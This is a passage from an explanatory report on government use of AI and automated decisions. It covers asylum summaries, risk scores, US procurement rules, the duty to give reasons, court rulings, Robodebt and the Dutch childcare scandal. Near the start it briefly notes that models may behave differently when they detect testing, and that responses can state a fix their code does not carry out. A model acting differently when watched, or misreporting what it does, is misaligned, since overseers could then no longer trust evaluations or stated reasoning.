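(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a test of 300 files finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 550 faulty summaries in 55,000 asylum summaries. This estimate assumes that the test files resemble real ones, and unusual claimants are the hardest to represent. Models may also detect when they are being tested and behave differently in real use.

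Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, health care and employment. The child welfare task was to predict what would happen to a child if the agency did not step in. The obvious method, training on every past case, gets this wrong because the agency's help changed some of the outcomes.

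In a hypothetical example, an agency receives reports about 100 children who face similar risks. It helps 80 of them, and 8 of those come to its attention again, as do 10 of the 20 it does not help. A model trained on all 100 children estimates their risk at 18%, although the risk without help is 50%. An agency that followed the model would therefore ignore the children its help protects. One remedy is to train only on children who received no help, provided that the recorded facts account for the differences between the two groups.

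Without guidance in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 dealt with this problem in the child welfare task. Among five newer models tested in September, 23% of responses did. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100% of responses were correct. Changing the prompt can therefore almost reverse a test's result, and a new version of the model can also change it.

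In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without guidance, the text acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it. A test that graded only the text would have passed these responses. This is another reason not to assume that a model's stated reasoning describes what it does. Analysts might not correct such choices. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices, such as what to measure.

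### "Unbiased AI" in American procurement

Someone must also decide what counts as a good answer in a test. In the United States, the president did this for the models that federal agencies buy, in the July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order sets two principles. Truth-seeking means that a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its outputs.

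The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, turned these principles into contract terms in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for at least a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political subjects. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

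The neutrality principle applies to what developers build into a system. It allows ideological judgements that the user's prompt asks for or that users can readily see. The rules therefore cover what the vendor builds in more closely than the agency's own prompt, which determined what Mr Hale's summary emphasised.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the executive order as protecting Americans from AI outputs that sacrifice accuracy to ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that put ideology before truth. The distinction is reasonable because any buyer can set conditions, but a very large buyer's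 conditions may also influence what vendors sell to everyone else.

The Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, expects the order to promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies must fit their models to an agency's definition of truth and neutrality. Hickok supports the stated aims but considers the enforcement weak, because vendors can evaluate themselves and agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She adds that a coalition including her own organisation told OMB that xAI's model Grok breached the order, and that the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

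A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, would have reduced the reliance on vendors' own tests. The March draft would have let the government run automated assessments, suspend a model that failed and charge the vendor for removing it (Mondaq, *AI For Government*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a revised draft (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Around the start of October, GSA issued a version for immediate use that incorporated some of the comments (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). That version appears to have dropped most of the wording on unbiased AI.

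### Comparing the American and Dutch approaches

| | US executive order and OMB guidance | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the values | The president | City staff, mainly internal experts |
| Values | Truth-seeking, ideological neutrality | Energy use, social bias, factuality, honesty, open training data, cost |
| Who runs the tests | Mostly vendors | The city |
| Effect | A condition of the contract | A public overview that helps staff choose |

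Amsterdam's factuality and honesty scores measure roughly what the American order calls truth-seeking. Hickok doubts that truth-seeking is enforceable, since language models have no mechanism for determining facts. But an agency can still count a model's wrong answers, as Amsterdam did.

The American order and Amsterdam's experts differ most on bias. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "pervasive and destructive" ideology, while the experts put inclusion first and gave political bias a lower priority. Both governments can still use the same method, since OMB suggests pairs of prompts on political subjects and Amsterdam varied gender and origin in its hiring tests. A model could pass one government's tests and fail the other's even if neither government made a technical mistake.

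The American approach has the advantage that an elected president chose the principles and can enforce them through contracts. Amsterdam's process has a weaker democratic basis, and some of the staff the city interviewed wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. But the city runs the tests itself and publishes the results. Hickok complains that Americans, by contrast, see little beyond the names of the models their government uses. Samson and colleagues warn that their simple scores could encourage simplistic conclusions.

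### AI that follows the law

Some legal scholars propose starting from the law instead of a chosen list of values. Governments would use AI built to follow the law and refuse unlawful instructions, even from the official in charge. Their main argument is that human staff can refuse an unlawful order, and an authority loses this check if it replaces them with software that carries out any instruction.

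Such a model would still need to interpret the law. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), which examines a shared-parenting scenario under Czech family law, cites research finding that language models interpret law inconsistently and differently from people. If a model refused whenever its interpretation differed from the agency's, the vendor's training would in effect settle legal questions that belong to the courts. It seems safer for the model to flag the conflict, cite the provision and leave the decision to an official, with a record that a court or auditor can check. This gives less protection than refusal would against an official determined to break the law.

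Procurement terms could also be an obstacle. The March draft of the GSA clause would have barred vendors from refusing to produce certain outputs on the basis of their own discretionary policies. A refusal on legal grounds is different, but an agency and a vendor could easily disagree about whether a particular refusal was based on law or on the vendor's policy.

Even a model that interpreted every statute correctly would have no legal basis for choosing between the two summaries of Mr Hale's file. The law can forbid the council from ignoring his falls or treating him worse because of his origin. If the law requires both safety and independence without ranking them, the council has to decide which comes first. If the council publishes that decision as part of the prompt, Mr Hale's family can at least see it and argue against it.

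## The duty to give reasons and who answers for a wrong decision

A published prompt would show Mr Hale's family how the council ranks safety and independence for every applicant. If the council refuses to pay for his care, its letter also has to explain how it reached that decision about him.

Reasons help the recipient understand a decision, and perhaps accept it. They also show the recipient what to dispute. If the letter says the council relied on daily visits by Mr Hale's daughter, he can reply that she comes three times a week. A court needs the reasons to check whether the council applied the right legal test. Officials who have to write down how the evidence supports a conclusion will also sometimes notice that the evidence doesn't support it.

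That last benefit largely disappears if a language model drafts the letter and the official only approves it, even if the letter is clear and correct. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) cites an argument that giving reasons can itself be a moral act, which suggests that an authority should not leave the task to software.

*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a university institute's submission to the Australian Senate, describes how Australia's tax office sent up to 200,000 automated letters about old tax debts without explaining how or why the debts had arisen. Without that explanation, recipients could hardly dispute the debts. The letters caused confusion and distress, and the office apologised.

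### What courts accept

The duty to give reasons usually comes from a statute or regulation. Australia's High Court held in Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond (1986) that the common law imposes no general duty. English courts also recognise no general duty, but they often require reasons as a matter of fairness. In the Doody case (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to give life prisoners reasons for the minimum terms he set. Without reasons, a prisoner had almost no way to find out whether the process had gone wrong.

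Where the duty exists, the English test in South Bucks v Porter (2004) allows reasons to be brief, but they must be intelligible and deal with the main disputed issues, so that the reader understands why the authority decided as it did. Canada's Supreme Court held in Vavilov (2019) that reasons must reflect the stakes, so a decision with severe effects on someone needs a fuller justification.

These tests concern the reasoning in the letter. They don't require the official to describe every document or tool she used, so they are easy to satisfy even when she relied on a faulty summary.

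### Sound reasoning from a faulty summary

In the shopkeeper's case, the summary left out that the police officer at the desk was one of the gang's collectors. An official relying on that summary might write: "You reported the gang to the police. You have not shown that they were unwilling to protect you, so I refuse your claim." The letter is intelligible, addresses the main issue and draws a reasonable conclusion from the facts it mentions, so it would probably pass the test in Porter.

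The decision could still be unlawful if the official relied on an incomplete summary. In Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend (1986), an Australian minister had decided a land claim after reading a departmental summary that left out important information from a mining company. The High Court set the decision aside. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister may rely on a summary and that small omissions do not invalidate the decision. But if the summary leaves out a material fact that the minister is legally bound to consider, the minister has failed to consider it. This reasoning should also apply to a summary written by an AI system.

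English law offers a similar route. The Court of Appeal held in E v Home Secretary (2004), an asylum case, that a mistake of fact can make a decision unlawful if the fact is objectively verifiable, the claimant was not responsible for the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the reasoning. The interview transcript would easily prove what the shopkeeper had said.

A decision can therefore be unlawful even when the official's reasoning is sound and fully stated, because the official never considered a fact that had to be considered. The letter gives the shopkeeper a clue, since it does not mention the officer. But she may conclude that the official disbelieved her, and prepare an appeal about her credibility when the fault was an omission. To discover that fault, she needs to know that a summary existed and compare it with the transcript.

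The summary itself would help her much more than an explanation of how the model produced it. She knows what she said, so she can spot a missing passage without technical expertise. Data protection law generally lets people request their personal data, so she might be able to get the summary, but only if she knows to ask and no exemption applies.

### The legal opinion on the British asylum tools

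In the legal opinion of March 2026, published as Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), three barristers argue that fairness entitles claimants, without having to ask, to know that officials use AI in their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they consider this argument strongest for the interview summaries, because claimants are well placed to correct them. They call the failure to inform claimants "likely to be unlawful".

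They make several other arguments more cautiously, as risks that depend on how officials use the tools:

- A public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it acts, which lawyers call the Tameside duty after a case of 1976. The barristers think the Home Office has a heightened duty to investigate the tools' accuracy, bias and effect on decisions, and whether a tool without AI could save as much time.
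- An official who relies on a summary instead of the evidence may ignore something relevant or make a material mistake of fact.
- The European Convention on Human Rights requires rigorous examination of claims by people who fear torture, and unreliable summaries could prevent this.
- The Home Office may breach data protection law if the summaries misstate personal data, and its equality duty if it has not properly assessed discrimination.

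The evidence on accuracy is especially limited for the country-information tool. The barristers found no measurement of its errors, only a survey in which 5% of users lacked confidence in its accuracy.

The government says the tools assist officials and replace no part of the decision. The barristers found no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the source material, but the minister has since told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence. If officials do so in practice, the argument about ignored evidence becomes much weaker, but not the argument about informing claimants, because that concerns their chance to correct the record before the official decides.

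The minister replies that the Home Office never told claimants about its internal processes before it used AI either. This argument has some force, since nobody expects an official to hand over her own notes of an interview. But an official who writes notes has already heard or read the evidence, whereas the AI summary may be the first account of it that she sees.

Disclosure would also take time, as the opinion's critics could fairly point out. If 40% of claimants sent corrections and an official spent 30 minutes considering each claimant's, disclosure would add an average of 12 minutes per case, about half of the 23 minutes that a summary saved in the pilot. But if many of the corrections were justified, that would be a reason to doubt the saving itself.

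The Home Office has also departed from the government's own guidance. Open Rights Group reports that the department, answering a parliamentary question of April 2026, confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the *AI Playbook* and referred to the pilots. The pilots ran in 2024, before the playbook appeared in February 2025, so the timing explains why they didn't follow it but not why the later rollouts didn't. The playbook isn't a statute, but English courts generally expect public bodies to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to.

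No court has ruled on these arguments. The opinion is advice that a campaign group commissioned, and its authors had only public information about the tools.

### Secret scores in American courts

A score creates a different problem, because a letter that relies on one may give no real reason. A claimant cannot tell from "Your score was 60" what she could dispute.

American courts have dealt with this under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property, including certain jobs and benefits. Houston's school district used secret scores from a private company to judge teachers and could dismiss those who scored badly. In 2017, a federal court ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to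 dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and at first treated it as a trade secret. In K.W. v Armstrong (2016), a federal judge held that the tool violated due process because the unreliable data behind it produced arbitrary budgets. The claimants could show this only because the litigation gave them access to the formula and its data. Better letters explaining the budgets would not have made them less arbitrary.

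The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more tolerant of secrecy in State v Loomis (2016). It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, when sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court noted that Loomis could check the information entered about him, though he could not see how the tool weighed it.

The rulings depend partly on how much the decision relies on the score. If a score can lead to someone losing her job or having her care budget cut, she needs some way to check it, whereas a court may accept a secret score as one factor among several. This distinction assumes that courts can tell how much the score affected the decision. A judge may sincerely list four other reasons for a sentence and still have made it longer because of the score.

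### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. For years, organisations could avoid the restriction by having a person take the last step. When a company calculated a score for another organisation to use, the company would say it had decided nothing, and the organisation would say a person had decided.

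The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in the SCHUFA case (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a woman who wanted a loan, and the bank refused her. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know.

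The case concerned a private contract, but the restriction also binds public authorities, so the same reasoning should apply when officials routinely follow a risk score. The court set no percentage for "strongly". Counting how often officials follow a score would not establish whether they rely on it strongly, because a high rate may mean only that the score is usually right.

The SCHUFA ruling is harder to apply to language models. A model's summary of an interview gives no probability and recommends no result, so it is less easily called a decision, even if it determines what the official knows.

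In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to give it to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

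Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a public body or company bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated. The list of high-risk uses includes public benefits and asylum, although an authority might argue that a tool that only prepares material is not high-risk. The EU has postponed most high-risk duties for these uses to December 2027, and claimants may be unable to rely on Article 86 until then.

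French law has gone further since 2016 for decisions by public bodies:

| | When it applies | What the person can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after the two rulings | A solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | A decision based on a listed high-risk system that the person believes harms them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
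| French administrative law | A decision about an individual taken on the basis of an algorithm | How far and in what way the algorithm contributed, the data, the parameters and their weights, and the operations carried out |

France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules beyond the authority's control, because the authority could not explain it in detail. A benefits authority with a readable scoring model could satisfy all three laws. If it used a language model, it could describe the tool's role, but nobody could give the parameters "and their weights" in a form a claimant would understand.

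None of these European rights clearly entitles the shopkeeper to learn which passage the summary left out. British courts also do not have to follow the two EU rulings, because both came after Britain left the EU.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

The European cases concern whether a machine's output counts as a decision when a human then acts on it. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian court had to determine whether the tax office had made a decision when no human had reached the conclusion in its letter.

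A tax official entered details into a computer system, which used a template to produce a letter telling Mr Pintarich that a single payment would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later said that it had never decided to waive the interest. The Full Federal Court agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had not gone through that mental process, so the letter did not bind the tax office. The dissenting judge, Justice Kerr, argued that the legal idea of a decision has to change as authorities automate their work.

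The majority's rule prevents the loss of public money through a badly designed template. But it leaves the citizen with the risk of the authority's mistake, and he cannot tell from the letter whether anyone intended its contents. The rule also makes fully automated decisions legally doubtful unless a statute authorises them.

Australia's parliament has often provided such authority. By 2024, 46 provisions in its statutes let a computer make decisions, according to Brennan and colleagues. Such provisions commonly treat the computer's result as the decision of the head of the agency. This supplies the decision-maker missing in Pintarich, at least as a legal fiction.

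The disability insurance bill of 2026 went further. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains that the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", meaning they could exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. They contrast two conditions for a benefit: whether a database lists someone as a citizen, which is a question of fact that software can answer, and whether someone is at risk of poverty, which requires judgement.

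A statute can treat a computer's result as the decision of the agency's chief executive, but that does not mean anyone reasoned their way to it. If the program applies readable rules, an official can give reasons by writing down the rules and facts that produced the result. If the program is a black-box model, the official has to guess why it produced the result or come up with new reasons, which would not be the basis for the program's decision.

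### What became of the disability bill

Brennan and colleagues also objected to how the bill handled mistakes. Only the chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one, and they could not delegate this power to staff. The bill did not require the chief executive to consider requests to use it. The bill preserved existing rights of review, but the main Act bars the chief executive from reviewing their own decisions. Brennan and colleagues therefore feared that internal review might become harder to get.

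The government described the power more modestly. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described computers carrying out "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", with suitable safeguards. The memorandum accompanying the bill described automating part of an action, with human oversight of the final decision, as an appropriate check. Brennan and colleagues replied that the bill's text did not require staff to oversee the final decision, and that every example of automation in the memorandum involved rejecting a claim.

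In July, the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's fact sheet on the Senate's changes, lists none on automation. One of the Senate's changes does strengthen the reasons given for debts, by requiring the agency to tell a participant why a debt exists, allow 28 days for a response and then explain any decision to recover the money. The recipients of the tax letters lacked roughly these protections.

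The bill is now law. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force, in a version dated 20 August. Neither fact sheet mentions removing the power to automate judgements. Some of the scheme's other changes start only in 2027 or 2028. The effect of this power will depend on which decisions the agency automates.

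Parliament passed the Act a month after the government asked its Attorney-General to develop general rules for automated decisions, iTnews reported. The royal commission on Robodebt had called for such rules in 2023.

### The problem of many hands

Even when a court finds a decision unlawful, it may be unclear who should answer for the error. In Britain, officials decide asylum claims in the Home Secretary's name, so a claimant brings her case against the Home Secretary. If she wins a judicial review, the court usually cancels the decision and the department decides again. This settles who must correct her case, but not who caused the fault or who has to stop it from happening to others.

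The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. In the shopkeeper's case, the contributions might look like this:

| | Possible contribution | Answers to | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Approved the tool without a check on every summary | Parliament | Officials have to read all the evidence |
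| Agency | Wrote the prompt, left out references and raised targets | Courts, auditors and inspectors | The pilot found no effect on decisions |
| Official | Relied on the summary | Managers | The target left no time to compare it with the transcript |
| Vendor | Supplied a model that tends to drop such passages | The agency, under its contract | The agency chose to use a general product for asylum claims |

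Every defence could be true. If each person's contribution seems excusable, an inquiry may end without identifying anyone who has to do something differently.

Errors can also arise between people's areas of responsibility. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", which found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled people's income support. In such a case, the people who write the law and the people who maintain the software may each do their own work correctly, while nobody has the job of checking that the software still matches the law.

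The vendor is the hardest party for the claimant to take to court, because she has no contract with it and judicial review normally applies only to public bodies. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, argues that responsibility for a system's errors passes from the company that supplies it to the organisation that uses it. That is partly right, because the organisation chooses the system's task, but it often can't see or fix the fault.

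English law gives public authorities little excuse for not knowing whether their software is biased. In the Bridges case (2020), South Wales Police could not establish this for their facial recognition software because the manufacturer treated its training data as confidential. The Court of Appeal held that the police had breached their equality duty, which they could not delegate to the manufacturer. To meet the duty, an authority therefore has to secure access to the information in its contract, test the tool itself or not use it.

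Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests that the law could go further and prohibit a public-sector system if its engineers cannot explain how or why it produced an error. This would come close to a general ban on language models, since engineers can seldom explain why a model omitted a particular detail from a summary. Such a ban seems proportionate for a tool that decides claims but excessive for one that transcribes meetings, where someone can correct an error without knowing its cause.

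### Ethics sinks

When many people contribute to a decision, responsibility spreads among them. It can also seem to disappear when an agency blames "the system" for a mistake and people accept that answer. Schmitz and Bryson call this an ethics sink, a gap in responsibility that people overlook because they wrongly treat something, such as an AI system, as a moral agent.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that only humans can hold responsibility in a bureaucracy. In their account, officials give up much of their personal discretion, and in return they carry little blame as long as they follow the rules. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. This works only because people at every level care about their jobs, reputations and freedom, and so respond to reward and punishment. Software can be programmed to react to penalties, but its operator can remove that reaction at any time.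 Shutting down a faulty model may be sensible, but it punishes nobody and gives nobody a reason to take more care.

They argue that ethics sinks result from decisions about the technology and the institution, so AI does not inevitably create them and people can design them out. They propose three conditions for using AI: clear and fair lines of human responsibility, staff who can verify that the system works correctly, and no loss of the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its capacity for long-term stewardship. The last condition includes keeping enough officials with different moral outlooks, because some will question instructions that others would follow.

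The second condition can be met without anyone understanding the model's internal workings. If a system highlights points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the system is right. Schmitz and Bryson claim that such checking is always feasible in a bureaucracy, loosely assuming that the bureaucracy continues to work with texts people can read.

This seems too optimistic for the tools that matter most here. An official can find an omission in an interview summary only by reading the whole transcript, which cancels much of the time saved. She cannot verify a 20% risk of fraud from a single case, because the claim turns out to be either fraudulent or not. Checking the scores' accuracy requires comparing many of them with outcomes, so the managers who can order that comparison have to be responsible for the scores.

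If an authority blames the official anyway, it creates what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The official absorbs the blame for a system she could not control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. She loses the protection officials normally receive in return for limited discretion. The managers who chose the tool also learn nothing, because the file shows that a named person was responsible.

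The better rule is to hold people responsible for what they control. The official should answer for ignoring evidence she had time to read, and the managers for the targets, the prompt and the lack of references. The minister should answer to Parliament for approving a tool without adequate tests. Brennan and colleagues recommend writing part of this into law by requiring any provision that lets a computer decide to name the officers legally responsible. That would not settle every dispute about blame, but it would prevent an agency from blaming the software and inquiring no further.

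### Finding out that a tool exists

Nobody can ask for reasons about a tool, or call anyone to account for it, without knowing that it exists. In October 2025, Australia's Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 federal agencies that the law authorises to automate decisions. Mondaq summarises what they disclosed in the information that freedom of information law requires them to publish:

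| | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that they automate decisions | 4 | 17% |
| Mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they use them | 9 | 39% |
| Did not mention automated decisions | 10 | 43% |

None of the 23 agencies had published guidelines or policies on the subject. The review looked only at websites, and an agency may not use its legal power to automate decisions, so some of the ten may have had nothing to disclose. The public couldn't tell these agencies from any that automate decisions without saying so. The Commissioner recommended that agencies publish which decisions they automate, with examples, and the principles they follow.

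According to Mondaq, from 10 December 2026 organisations under Australian privacy law will have to state in their privacy policies whether software makes or "substantially shapes" decisions with significant effects on individuals. That wording could cover a summary tool that the EU's rule on solely automated decisions would probably miss. However, an agency that regards its tool as only an aid may still decide that the duty does not apply.

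Britain's register of algorithms has the same weakness. Government policy, not statute, requires central departments to register tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Neither asylum tool was in the register when Open Rights Group published the legal opinion. The Home Office's view is that the tools replace no part of the decision, which could make registering them seem less important, but a tool can strongly influence a decision without replacing any part of it. The Public Law Project, a charity, does some of the government's disclosure for it. It compiles its own register from whatever information it can obtain, and lists many other uses of technology in Home Office asylum work.

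Even from a complete register, the shopkeeper would learn only that the Home Office uses a summary tool, not whether it used one in her case. The Home Office could tell her that in a line of her decision letter and attach the summary.

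## Which harms cannot be undone, and how many people they reach

A line in the decision letter helps the shopkeeper only if she can use it in time. If Britain has already returned her to the town where the police officer works with the gang, a court can still cancel the refusal, but it cannot undo what happened to her there. Some errors do their damage before any appeal is heard, though authorities often treat errors as temporary because people can appeal.

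### What money can and cannot repair

Compensation can fully repair a loss of money if it arrives soon enough and with interest, but for other harms it is at best a substitute.

| Harm | What the authority can do later | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful debt | Refund it with interest | Sometimes a home, a car or a credit record |
| Missed care | Start the care | Health that declined in the meantime |
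| Lost years | Pay compensation | Work, study or family life in those years |
| Loss of a child | Return the child | The time apart, and sometimes the bond |
| Removal to danger | Let a survivor come back | Whatever the person suffered there |
| Death | Pay the relatives | The person's life |

Delay can make a repairable harm permanent. A tenant who gets her money back within a week loses very little, but if she has to wait two years, she may lose her flat.

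Compensation schemes set payments even for harm that cannot be undone. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told victims of Robodebt, the debt scheme described below, what they could claim. People made ill by a false debt could get up to A$50,000, and people distressed by their financial loss could get up to A$20,000. If a debt contributed to a person's death, those closest to them could claim for themselves only if the death had caused them a recognised psychiatric illness, not just grief.

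### How one fault reaches thousands

A manager who compares caseworkers' files may notice that one caseworker decides differently from the rest, but when software applies a wrong rule to every case, there is no colleague's result to compare it with. The people affected seldom know one another, and each may read the letter about her own case and assume that she filled in a form badly. If she appeals and wins, the tribunal corrects the decision in her case, but the software keeps applying the rule to everyone else.

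The number of people harmed is:

people harmed = decisions per week × error rate × weeks until the fault is found

If a system makes 2,000 decisions a week and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, the fault harms 1,040 people if it takes 26 weeks to find. If 5% of them suffer permanent harm, that is 52 people. If the fault takes three years to find, the totals rise to 6,240 and 312. The share of people permanently harmed would probably rise too, because people run out of savings.

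Opacity increases the number of weeks. Suppose the authority examines a rule only after 20 people have made complaints that recognisably describe the same fault. In the example, the fault harms 40 people a week. If the letters explain the calculation and 10% of those harmed make such a complaint, the authority gets four a week and acts after five weeks, when the fault has harmed 200 people. If the letters explain nothing and only 1% do so, it acts after 50 weeks and 2,000 people. In general:

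people harmed = complaints needed / share of those harmed who make one

This formula does not include the number of decisions or the error rate. A rarer fault takes longer to come to light, but by then it has harmed just as many people. An authority that relies on complaints can therefore reduce the harm only by helping people recognise the fault or by acting after fewer complaints.

Both formulas assume that an authority stops using a rule once somebody finds a fault in it, but in Robodebt, officials knew about the fault before the scheme began.

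### Robodebt

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Australian government tried to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. Software took a person's yearly wages from tax records, divided them evenly among the year's fortnights and compared each share with the wages the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was higher, the person had to show that their report was right. If they failed, the Department of Human Services demanded money.

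Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no wages. Robodebt would have averaged his earnings over the whole year, assumed that he earned A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, and inferred that he had concealed A$13,000. It was a rules-based tool with no machine learning, and its calculation was simple enough to do on paper.

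The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* describes the early warnings. In a 2014 departmental analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, though the summary does not give the size of the differences. That same year, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law, which measures income by the fortnight. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the budget plans had assumed, and the method treated a failure to respond as a failure to disprove the debt.

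The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and the scheme started that July. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal held that averaging was unlawful, but the department did not appeal the decision or stop the scheme. Officials withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, then sent it with a false explanation. In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme ended only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

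That was more than four years after the start. LSJ reports that the government refunded about 430,000 debts. If these had arisen at an even rate, about 260,000 (60%) would have come after the tribunal's ruling. The true number may be lower, because notices peaked before the ruling and the department suspended averaging in some cases for part of 2017.

Robodebt affected about 450,000 people according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), and more than half a million according to the BBC's *Robodebt*. The BBC reports that the royal commission found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". By July 2017 the minister for human services knew of at least two deaths that relatives had linked to the scheme. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*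 quotes the commission's finding that the deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases but never to a review of the scheme.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including publishing the tribunal's important first-level social security rulings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two senior officials. One had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

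In the first settlement, in 2020, the government agreed to refund more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. The victims agreed to this without knowing what officials had known, and they appealed after the royal commission published the evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. Under the proposal in the notice to victims, about A$404 million of this would go to their claims and most of the rest to the company that had funded the lawsuit. That would average about A$3,200 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered. Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. The affair has cost the government more than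 A$2.4 billion, although it had expected to collect over A$1 billion.

A better explanation would have helped many recipients. A seasonal worker who read "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have known exactly what to dispute. The officials responsible already had the legal advice, so a better explanation would not have informed them. Publishing that advice and the tribunal's ruling would probably have shortened the scheme far more than any technical account of the software, because lawyers and journalists could have applied them to every debt.

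### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It used a scoring model to pick out risky claims, which officials then investigated. Of the three systems, only this one used machine learning. NL Times reports that the model disproportionately flagged families with dual nationality.

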